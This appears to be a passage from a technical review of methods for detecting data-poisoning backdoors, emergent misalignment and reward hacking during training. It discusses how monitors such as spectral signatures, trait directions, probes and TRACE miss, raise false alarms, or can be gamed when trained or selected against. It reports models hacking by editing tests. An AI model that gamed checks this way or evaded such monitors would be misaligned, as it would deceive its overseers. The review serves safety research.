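The table gives the spectral method's AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "ceiling" column, calculated from Tamang's class sizes, gives the AUROC that a perfect ranking within each class would achieve.

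| Images | Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Ceiling | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% |

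Most of the apparent steady decline in the spectral results as poisoning increases comes from the scoring. Tamang replaces each score with its rank within the class, and every class has a top tenth, whether or not it contains poison. The highest-ranked clean images in untouched classes therefore tie with poisoned ones. On the X-rays, the spectral method ranked the images almost perfectly within the target class at every poisoning rate.

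In the last row, both methods missed the poisoning even though the trigger worked on 97% of test images. Tamang attributes the clustering result to the 35% limit, which would suppress the flag in a class that is half poisoned. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but the formula suggests a cause. When half of a class is poisoned, the overall average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. Squaring the distance from that average removes the difference in sign, so clean and poisoned examples get the same scores.

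The combined score reached at least 0.996 on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, it failed together with its components.

### False alarms from natural groups

A class can split into groups without any poisoning. Activation clustering raised false alarms in two of Tamang's five clean CIFAR-10 runs. It flagged a small share of the images in those runs, 3.5% and 3.0%, but that was still more than a thousand images each time. It flagged no images in the other three runs and no clean X-rays. Tamang suspects that some networks happen to separate visual subtypes or near-duplicates within a class.

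The 2018 studies did test mixed classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, and their filter still removed nearly all the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 and also found nearly all the poison. They suggest that a network need not separate subtypes that share a label but must still distinguish the classes that the poisoned images came from. But these tests measured whether poison remains visible in a varied class, not how often a clean, varied class looks poisoned. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer of Tran and colleagues' spectral method objected that the experiments did not check whether it would wrongly flag harmless outliers.

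Silhouette scores look less reliable in a later test. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained images carrying a trigger. The scores overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored near the top of the range. These triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained networks, so the result is weaker evidence about backdoors that come from poisoned data.

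Classes with distinctive natural features can also mislead detectors that have only the finished network. For each class, one such detector searches for the input that gives that class the largest lead over the runner-up. A backdoor makes an unusually large lead possible for the attacker's class, so the detector flags any class whose lead is an outlier.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) points out that a class that is easy to recognise can also reach a large lead. This causes a false alarm in a clean network, and in a backdoored one the easy class can make the attacker's class look unremarkable, so the detector misses it. The paper's remedy uses about ten clean images per class to learn which internal features normally identify that class, then penalises the search for using them. Any lead that remains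 should come mostly from a trigger.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced false alarms from 14% of trials to 4%. They fell from 24% to 14% on road signs and from 22% to 12% on a set of 40 more varied classes. With 0.1% of the training images poisoned and a trigger that affects a single class, the detector also identified the right target more often, in 96% of trials, up from 66%. Each percentage comes from 50 trials on only ten networks, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

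Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked. At one such rate, 0.1%, another detector with a reported accuracy of 95% at a 5% poisoning rate found only 54% of backdoors. It also raised false alarms in 48% of trials on clean networks. Detection rates measured on heavily poisoned data can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector works when little of the data is poisoned.

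### Neighbours and local dimension

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence against poisoned images whose labels look correct. This defence also depends on labels, because it flags a training example as suspicious when its label differs from those of the examples with the most similar representations.

Local intrinsic dimension needs no labels, and it might be unusually low for poisoned examples if the shared trigger makes them vary in fewer ways. But averaging it over all examples dilutes the signal, a problem effective rank shares. If clean examples have a local dimension of 20 and poisoned ones 5, then poisoning 1% of the data lowers the average only from 20 to 19.85.

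Ranking individual points would avoid the dilution, but an estimate from two neighbours is very noisy. Under TwoNN's assumptions, a point in a region of dimension d gives an estimate of 5 or less with probability e^(−d/5). A cut-off of 5 would flag 37% of the poisoned examples (d = 5) and 1.8% of the clean ones (d = 20). With 1% of the data poisoned, it would flag about five clean examples for every poisoned one. Using more neighbours helps only up to the size of the poisoned group, because a larger neighbourhood includes clean points.

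### Models with no classes to split by

Chen and colleagues tried activation clustering on one text task, in which a model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The method found all the poisoned reviews, but the model was still a classifier with two labels.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative task, in which a model reads code and writes a summary. The backdoor makes the model write one particular false sentence. Summaries have no class labels, so the filter can't first narrow its search to one class.

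Their main experiments used two older code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. They scored examples along several leading directions, removed those with the highest scores, and retrained. Without filtering, every attack worked 100% of the time. The table shows how often each of three kinds of trigger still worked on the triggered examples that remained after filtering. The first number is for the settings earlier studies used, and the bracketed number is for the best settings Le and colleagues found.

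| Share of data poisoned | Fixed trigger | Varied trigger | Trigger adapted to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| 5% | 98% (28%) | 100% (4%) | 0% (0%) |
| 10% | 100% (42%) | 100% (99%) | 39% (14%) |

The best settings depended on the poisoning rate, which a defender doesn't know. At 1% poisoning, using ten or more directions left the attacks with an average success rate of 11%, compared with 98% using three or fewer. At 5%, fewer directions did slightly better. This fits the variance formula, because rare poison adds little variance and may appear only in the weaker directions. Le and colleagues also chose the bracketed settings after measuring how well the attacks survived, so those figures show what the method could achieve with hindsight.

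They then tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion weights and 1% of the data poisoned. With the usual settings, the fixed and varied triggers still worked every time, and the adapted trigger worked 25% of the time. Using 50 directions reduced the varied trigger's success rate to 50% and the adapted trigger's to 12.5%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. These round percentages suggest that only a few test examples remained, so the comparison between settings is weak.

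For the varied trigger, the filter removed roughly 96% of the poison, leaving about 4 poisoned examples in every 10,000 that remained. The backdoor still survived, so a filter can catch most of the poison and fail to protect the model.

Le and colleagues also define "false positive rate" as the share of flagged examples that are clean, rather than the usual share of clean examples that are flagged, so their figure can't be compared directly with Tamang's 3%. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and the filter removes 10% of it, at least 90% of the flagged examples are clean, but the filter has flagged only about 9% of the clean data.

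### Would the signal come early enough?

All these tests examined networks that had already learned the trigger. The geometric signal may grow along with the backdoor, since neither of the 2018 methods worked well on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that the network itself separates poisoned examples from clean ones, because the trigger is a strong clue to the label and training amplifies it. If so, poisoned examples would be hardest to distinguish before the network has learned to rely on the trigger, when a warning would be most useful.

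Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They measured how far triggered images stood apart from clean ones under ten attacks, and warn that a small separation often means the backdoor never took hold. In one case, the poisoned and clean images overlapped almost completely, and the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. They compared finished networks, so their results don't show when the separation appears during training.

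Even when a backdoor works, the size of the signal depends on the measure. With a simple patch on CIFAR-10, reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered the silhouette score from 0.51 to 0.36 but raised the distance between the two distributions from 2.0 to 2.5. The trigger worked every time at both rates. Tajalli and colleagues could compute these measures only because they knew which images carried the trigger.

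Some systems run detectors while training continues. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), many participants train a shared model on their own private data. Each participant uses spectral signatures and clustering to pick out suspicious examples during training, and the system uses patterns learned from those examples to remove the backdoor afterwards. The detection step still produces only a list of examples, with no alarm for the run as a whole. The paper also reports that another defence, which inspects participants' gradients during training, had a false-alarm rate of up to 51.5% when its clean reference set was small.

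*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the participation ratio, a relative of effective rank, to decide how many activation directions to suppress in a backdoored network. It subtracts the average clean activation from the activations of images that carry known triggers, then computes the ratio on the differences. For a network with four triggers, the paper settled on 18 directions. Backdoor activity can therefore spread over many directions, which helps explain why these attacks still worked 12% to 18% of the time against spectral signatures, a defense that ranks examples along a single direction. But computing the ratio this way requires a set of images known to carry the triggers, which someone monitoring for an unknown attack wouldn't have.

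A practical monitor could use the training examples instead of the clean probe set, since the network already computes their representations. It would have to group examples by something other than class, such as source or target text, so that rare poisoned examples make up a larger share of at least one group. The representations would also come from slightly different weights at each step, and ordinary learning would shift them too. Testing this would require matched clean and poisoned runs, with the trigger's success rate measured at every checkpoint to see whether poisoned and clean representations separate before the trigger starts to work.

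## Do monitors that know what to look for do better?

The detectors that worked best on backdoors and reward hacking used information that effective rank doesn't use, such as class labels or, in InfoRM's case, human preferences. Other monitors measure a network's activity along a single direction. Each measurement takes about as little computation as a shape statistic, but someone first has to choose a direction with a particular failure in mind, and usually label examples.

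### Measuring along a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference in means. Suppose honest answers have an average representation of (1, 2) and hacked answers an average of (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A monitor scores a new answer by multiplying its coordinates by these two numbers and adding the results. The average honest answer scores 2.2 and the average hacked one 7.2. An answer at (2, 5) scores 5.2, so a monitor with its threshold at the midpoint, 4.7, would flag it.

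A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but it fits the weights to labelled examples so that the score separates the two groups as well as possible. If the second coordinate varied widely for unrelated reasons, the probe would give it less weight, whereas the difference in means would not. But with few examples and thousands of coordinates, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

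Scores along a direction can change a lot while the cloud of representations keeps the same shape. If training moved every representation by 5 units along (0.6, 0.8), an average honest answer would score like a hacked one. But effective rank, intrinsic dimension and cluster entropy would not change, because none of them depends on the cloud's position.

### Seven directions for emergent misalignment

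Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests a monitor for it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions for the model to show it and five to do the opposite, and paired every instruction with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the model's average representations under the two kinds of instruction. They computed the directions once, before fine-tuning.

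Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the representations, and recorded how far this average had moved along each direction. The monitor therefore tracks the position of the cloud of representations.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on four calibration datasets and had GPT-4o judge its answers at every checkpoint. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the real share is above 6%, and the monitor flags it if the predicted share is above 6%.

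The test used three other datasets, with 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares it with monitors that had different inputs.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
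| Seven directions of greatest movement (PCA) | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the average shift, ignoring direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the average representation moved most in the calibration runs, regardless of what they mean. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

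The researchers did not test effective rank or intrinsic dimension. The PCA and shift-size monitors are the nearest substitutes, but both follow the centre of the cloud rather than its shape.

### How much credit the directions deserve

Some of the advantage comes from the random forest. With a linear fit, the seven traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones, a worse trade-off than PCA with a linear fit. PCA did much worse with a random forest, missing 58.5% of dangerous checkpoints.

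The size of the shift is also a better signal than its 24% miss rate suggests. The monitor based on it scored a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one 95.9% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the seven traits. A different threshold might have caught some of the dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed.

The 2.0% false-alarm rate comes from an easy test. Only 12 of the 36 runs stayed harmless, and all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences, which moved the representations only slightly. The monitor never went off in those runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

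A harder test used a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to the same prompt for each dangerous one, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on one set or the other. Fine-tuning on the safe answers moved the Llama model 72% as far as fine-tuning on the dangerous ones, but led to no misaligned answers. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. This is the best evidence that the chosen directions can distinguish harmful change from harmless change of a similar size.

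The choice of traits matters more than their number. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same results as using all seven traits. The combination of harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness had the best worst-case score in calibration, but it missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from the Llama model.

The monitor still doesn't give early warning, since it usually goes off at the same step as the danger point. Even a lead of one reading would be hard to trust, because each checkpoint's label is based on at most 72 answers. With all 72, a checkpoint is labeled safe if four answers are misaligned and dangerous if five are, so a single answer can change the label.

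### Where the monitor needed recalibration

The main experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the results of changing the training method or other conditions.

| Change | Without recalibration | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded trait instructions | 8.8% missed | 4.6% missed with a new threshold |
| Training all the weights | 21.7% missed | 8.9% missed with a threshold chosen in hindsight |
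| New model, Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | None missed, 7.4% false alarms | None missed, 5.9% false alarms |
| New model, Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) | All missed | 16.4% missed after refitting on its own runs |
| Model already misaligned at the start | All missed | No reliable setting found |

Training all the weights moved the representations most of the way within 10 steps, compared with about 60 steps under LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well but underestimated their misalignment, so many dangerous checkpoints fell below the threshold.

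Longer training caused the opposite problem, false alarms, because harmless fine-tuning also moves representations if it goes on long enough. In harmless runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A version that also used the step number, and whose calibration data included a long harmless run, flagged at most 2.8% of harmless checkpoints in any model and missed no dangerous ones. An engineer could make a similar correction to a shape statistic that drifts in healthy training.

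### Drift without misalignment

Other researchers had reported that a model's weights turn sharply as emergent misalignment begins, which would give an alarm that needs no labels. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this claim on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tried the reverse order.

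The measure is the cosine similarity between two vectors at each training step. One points from the current LoRA weights to those of five steps earlier, and the other points to those of five steps later. The similarity is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and 1 if they have turned back the way they came. It spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In every phase, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming misaligned or recovering, and the swings grew larger in later phases.

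These results are about the adapter weights of one model, so they don't refute the trait-space monitor, which measures how far representations have moved in fixed directions. But they are evidence against treating any sharp turn in training as a sign of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also found that answer length had skewed one of their results, a problem that could affect any monitor tested on such data. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again. The safe and dangerous answers about extreme sports may also differ in length, so the trait-space result would be more convincing if length were controlled.

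### Directions for reward hacking

The three directions in *From Rebound to Remedy* represent shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated. These directions hardly changed as the models learned to hack, so they could be used to score responses throughout training.

The researchers found each direction from 60 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with no code in them. In one pair, the first sentence is a proposal to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second is a proposal to fix the underlying problem. Each direction correctly ordered all 20 held-out pairs.

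They then scored the responses of two small models during reinforcement learning on programming problems. The average shortcut score stayed level in runs where the model could not edit the tests, and rose with the share of hacks in runs where it could. A random hack had a higher shortcut score than a random non-hack 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The scores for deception and evaluation awareness followed hacking much less consistently.

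This is a good detector, and unlike effective rank, it has been compared across matched hacking and clean runs. But its score rose as hacking spread, and the study reports no lead time.

Two other monitors from 2026 evaluate a model's activity while it writes an answer. For *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert each activation into a set of features with only a few active at once, and trained linear classifiers to distinguish the features produced by the two kinds of fine-tuning.

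Wilhelm and colleagues tested the classifiers on models fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, the classifiers had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. (F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) However, the classifiers learned to recognise which data a model had trained on, not which of its answers were hacks, so they may partly detect the style of that data. The study compared finished models, so it did not test whether the classifiers' scores warn of hacking during training.

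In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied a 27-billion-weight model on long programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Of their 103 transcripts, 42 contained a successful hack. Another language model labelled the passages, with an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels.

Meek and colleagues found that the direction for passages about hacking and the direction for passages that decline to hack had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although the two choices are opposites. Both kinds of passage tend to occur just before the model acts, so a direction that contrasts hacking with all other text would partly detect that the model is about to act. They avoided this by contrasting hacking with declining, which cancels the shared part.

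The score along this direction seemed to jump around shortly before the model announced or carried out a hack, so the paper suggests that its maximum over a stretch of text may predict hacking better than its average. These jumps would give warning within a single attempt, perhaps early enough to interrupt it, but they would not forecast when a training run will start producing hacks.

### When reading the output is enough

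A probe adds little if the hack is visible in the output. Suppose a faulty checker accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, and the model learns to copy it. A one-line program can catch every copy by comparing the answer with that number, so even a perfect probe could do no better. A program can also detect rewritten tests by checking whether a response has replaced the test function. *From Rebound to Remedy* acknowledges that denying the model access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in its representations.

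Reinforcement learning also tends to favour obvious hacks. It can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and a model is more likely to produce a crude trick than a long, convincing argument for a false answer. A probe is most useful when no program can check the answer and the hack is well disguised, but it is also hard to label examples for the probe in those cases.

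### Signals from behaviour

Engineers can also look for hacking by testing the model on problems outside its training set. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) includes a gap between training and evaluation performance among four diagnostics for failures that the reward curve alone cannot distinguish.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, one model with 4 billion weights hacked 99.9% of new problems when it could edit the tests. With the tests locked, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without that access. New problems alone would not have revealed this, because the model could hack those too, so the evaluation also needs a grader without the loophole. The signal was weaker on a different programming benchmark, where the score fell from 68.2% to 57.3%.

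Another approach measures how much reasoning a model needs before it can obtain the reward. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. They cut off the model's written reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. Their score, TRACE, is the area under the resulting curve.

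Suppose the cuts come after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest model might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while one that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average of the five values, a rough measure of the area under the curve, is 0.36 for the honest model and 0.96 for the one that copies.

In one experiment, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. The model learned to exploit this loophole while still writing plausible mathematics. TRACE rose sharply once this hacking began and stayed flat in a run without the loophole. The length of the reasoning and the model's divergence from its starting point changed similarly in both runs, so neither measure distinguished them.

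TRACE needs no labelled examples of hacking, because its threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning. For one model with 3 billion weights, it reached an F1 score near 1 on mathematics, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. Again, the signal detected hacking as it appeared rather than beforehand.

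TRACE works only if the model needs its written reasoning to solve the task. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on this reasoning for multiple-choice questions, and one small model learned to hack without writing any, so there was nothing to cut. A model that keeps writing long after it has found the answer would also get a high score, even if it wasn't hacking. TRACE takes more compute than a probe because the model has to generate new answers at every cut.

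### What labels buy and what they cost

Labels let a monitor ignore large but harmless changes, which a shape statistic cannot do, but collecting them takes a lot of work. For each model, the trait-space researchers evaluated 156 calibration checkpoints with 72 questions each, or about 11,000 answers, and some of the training runs had to deliberately produce a misaligned model. After calibration, each reading needs only the 115 prompts and a few sums.

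The labels also have to cover the right kind of failure. In a further experiment, *Trait-space Monitoring* removed all the datasets of harmful medical, financial and professional advice from calibration and tested the monitor on them. It missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, so it could recognise misalignment from an unfamiliar subject. When the extreme-sports data was removed as well, it missed 68%. That left no dangerous calibration checkpoints for the Qwen and Gemma models and three for the Llama model, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. It missed only 1.9% in the Mistral model, which still had 65 dangerous examples from other datasets.

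Concept directions don't require examples of the failure, but somebody still has to describe it. The shortcut direction worked because the researchers had thought of shortcut-taking, and the deception direction would have been a poor substitute. TRACE works without a description of the loophole and can help find it. Wang and colleagues grouped responses by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed, and the model identified the disguised answers. But TRACE would miss a hack that takes as much reasoning as honest work.

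Specifying the failure in advance is still not enough if the monitor's inputs never trigger it, and 115 neutral prompts would probably not trigger a backdoor.

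## Does a statistic still warn once training or an attacker pushes on it?

In most experiments so far, researchers only monitored the statistic. It may stop working as a warning if developers add it to the training objective, if they use it to choose between runs, or if someone who controls the data tries to make the readings look normal. How well it holds up depends on how closely it is related to what the network does, and that relationship is loose.

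### The same outputs with a different spectrum

Suppose the next layer multiplies a layer's representation h by a weight matrix W to get the output Wh. If a matrix R rotates every representation and the next layer's weights become WR⁻¹, the output is still WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The spectrum doesn't change either.

Stretching does change the spectrum. Stretching a cloud with variances 8, 4, 2 and 2 tenfold along its first direction raises the first variance to 800 and lowers effective rank from 3.36 to 1.07. If the next layer's weights for that direction are divided by ten, the network's outputs are again identical, but an alarm for rank collapse would still go off.

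| Change to the representations | Next layer | Variances | Effective rank | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 3.36 | Original |
| Rotate | Undoes it | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 3.36 | Same |
| Stretch one direction tenfold | Undoes it | 800, 4, 2, 2 | 1.07 | Same |
| Rescale every direction to a variance of 1 | Undoes it | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Same |
| Multiply every vector by −1 | Unchanged | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 3.36 | Reversed |

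Unlike stretching, multiplying by −1 leaves effective rank unchanged but reverses the network's ranking of its possible answers.

In a real network, the next layer can't always undo a stretch exactly, because a normalisation step or a nonlinear function often comes in between. Truong and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves spectral entropy unchanged, provided the later normalisation is consistent. This doesn't cover stretching a single direction.

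Weight decay also penalises lopsided stretches. If the weights leading into and out of a direction each contribute 1 to the penalty, a tenfold stretch raises the total from 2 to about 100, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. But training on an objective that rewards a change in effective rank could change the rank without changing the network's behaviour.

### Rewarding a high stable rank

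Tang and Yang used a shape statistic as the training reward. Their method, SR-GRPO, applies GRPO to groups of eight answers and scores each answer by the stable rank of its last-layer token vectors, without first subtracting the vectors' average.

The vectors come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the model in training has to write different text to raise its reward. If the vectors came from the model in training, it could raise its reward by reshaping its own representations.

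Tang and Yang had some reason to expect better text. In 2,985 pairs of better and worse answers, the better answer had the higher stable rank 84% of the time when measured in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figure was 67% to 76% in four other models, although it was only 44% on the safety questions in one of them. In the Qwen model, effective rank picked out the better answer only 54.5% of the time, so closely related statistics can differ greatly in how well they track quality.

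The table shows average accuracy after training two small models with different rewards. The perplexity reward favours answers that the model itself finds predictable.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, science and knowledge | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, science and knowledge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.3% | 28.0% | 35.8% | 58.5% |
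| Learned reward model | 31.4% | 27.3% | 35.3% | 62.7% |
| Perplexity | 33.1% | 29.1% | 35.3% | 63.8% |
| Stable rank | 34.5% | 32.4% | 38.4% | 64.7% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 10% and 19% for the Qwen model, but these are relative to training with the learned reward model. The improvements over the starting model are about 4% and 16%. More than half of the gain in mathematics comes from one competition, where the score rose from one problem in 30 to four (3.3% to 13.3%). For the DeepSeek model, the perplexity reward produced most of the same gain in mathematics.

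In these results, the models showed no sign of raising stable rank without improving, and their ratings for open-ended conversation also went up. But training put only light pressure on stable rank, because it lasted 300 to 400 steps and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Writing less seems to be one shortcut to a higher reward, since answers with more sentences tended to have a lower stable rank (a correlation of −0.37). Stable rank's correlations with measures of coherence were only about 0.3, and they come from ordinary answers, so they don't show how it would score strange text that a model had learned to write for the reward.

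Even if the answers improve, stable rank can no longer serve as an independent check on them. Training has selected for high stable rank, so we would expect a high value whether the model is writing better answers or exploiting the measure.

### Penalising the distance that sets off the alarm

Miao and colleagues put their own hacking alarm under the same kind of pressure. The alarm, MOP, counts responses that lie unusually far from the supervised model's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. Their penalty, IBL, subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward, so the policy maximises

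reward − γ × distance

Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 3 at a distance of 11, and a hack gets 6 at a distance of 20. With γ = 0.2, the totals (reward minus γ times distance) are 0.8 and 2.0, so training still favours the hack. With γ = 0.5, they are −2.5 and −4.0, so training favours the honest answer.

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as planning for the worst case. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the compressed vector, and the preference data determines the weights only to within some margin. The lowest reward consistent with that margin is then the estimated reward minus a multiple of the distance. Responses far from the data lose the most because their rewards are the least certain. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including the weighted sum.

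The penalty seems to work. InfoRM alone had left some hacking on harmlessness prompts. On those prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the Llama 2 model trained with IBL 39% of the time and those of the model trained without it 16% of the time, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts the margin was much smaller, 28% to 24%. GPT-4 also labelled fewer responses as hacked with IBL, and MOP stayed low.

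The low MOP adds little to this evidence, because MOP counts large distances and the penalty reduces distances directly. MOP could be low because the policy has stopped hacking, or because it has learned hacks whose vectors lie among the normal ones. GPT-4's judgments support the first explanation because they don't use the distance. They are weaker evidence about subtle hacks, which GPT-4 could have missed.

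A policy under this penalty could also end up too close to the centre. If the compressed vectors have 128 numbers and fit a Gaussian, a normal response lies about 11.3 units from the centre. Only 1% of normal responses lie beyond 13.0 units, and only 1% lie within 9.7. But the penalty keeps falling as the distance shrinks to zero. A policy whose responses clustered 5 units from the centre would be highly abnormal, yet MOP would not flag any of them. A second cutoff for unusually small distances would catch them with almost no extra computation.

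### Steering grokking through geometry

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, deliberately changed a geometric statistic to make small networks generalise sooner. The method adds a penalty equal to the sum of all but the largest few eigenvalues (the variances along each direction). If the variances are 8, 4, 2 and 2 and the target is two directions, the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. The penalty starts after an initial period of normal training and gradually gets stronger.

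On modular addition, MLPs generalised 52 times sooner with the penalty, after about 7,000 steps on average instead of 362,000. Stronger weight decay alone reduced the average to 27,000 steps, so much of the speed-up was possible without geometry. Transformers generalised 1.5 to 2 times sooner with the penalty at its best settings for each task.

The penalty also shortened the delay between the collapse in dimension and generalisation. Kazanskii defined the collapse as the step where the participation ratio of the last hidden layer fell below half its initial value. In ordinary MLPs that generalised, this happened after about 19,000 steps, and generalisation followed about 264,000 steps later. With the penalty, the collapse came at about step 3,800 and generalisation only 2,000 to 3,000 steps later. The collapse still came first, but a forecast calibrated on ordinary runs would have overestimated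 the delay by a factor of about a hundred. The timing of the collapse also depended largely on when Kazanskii switched on the penalty, which was at step 2,000.

In wider transformers, the same penalty, applied to variance outside the four leading directions, prevented most networks from generalising within 200,000 steps. All ten networks with 64 or 128 coordinates generalised in that time without the penalty, but only three of ten did with it. Kazanskii doesn't report how far the dimension fell in the other seven. If the penalty reduced it as intended, a collapse alarm would have given seven false warnings.

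These experiments support the idea that geometry affects when a network generalises. But they also show that a statistic can lose its usual meaning when an engineer forces it to change.

### Choosing runs by their readings

Developers can optimize for a statistic without adding it to the objective, by discarding runs with bad readings or choosing the training recipe with the best ones. For example, Miao and colleagues propose using MOP to tune InfoRM's settings and to stop runs early.

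A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that using a statistic only to discard models that fail is much safer than training against it. Suppose 10 out of 100 training runs produce a model that does what its developers intend, and a test passes 90% of these good models and 10% of the bad ones. Nine good models and nine bad ones pass, so a developer who discards the failures has a 50% chance of keeping a good model. If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, and a small change to the weights is enough to pass it, the bad models may learn to pass while staying bad. The chance of ending up with a good model then stays near 10%.

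The benefit of discarding runs depends on how well the test separates good models from bad ones and on how common good models are. If only 1% of runs are good and good models are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2% of the models that pass are good. According to the post, engineers rarely sample recipes at random. They use each result to decide what to try next, which makes selection more like training. For instance, an engineer who wanted a more normal effective rank could adjust weight decay or the final learning rate, since Kulkarni and colleagues found that both can shift it.

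Tang and Yang's results suggest that mild selection on a statistic can be harmless. They sampled 4, 8 or 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest stable rank. Average accuracy rose with each increase in the number of samples, in all four models tested. They selected between answers rather than training runs, but there was no sign that choosing the highest stable rank out of 16 favoured bad answers.

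A test used to select models still can't then be used to check the ones that pass. All nine bad models that remain in the example have passed it, so repeating it would reveal nothing. A second test with the same error rates, but unrelated mistakes, would pass about eight of the good models and one of the bad ones, raising the share of good models to 90%. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some measures in training and hold others in reserve, because how well they can still check the result depends on the measures they don't train on.

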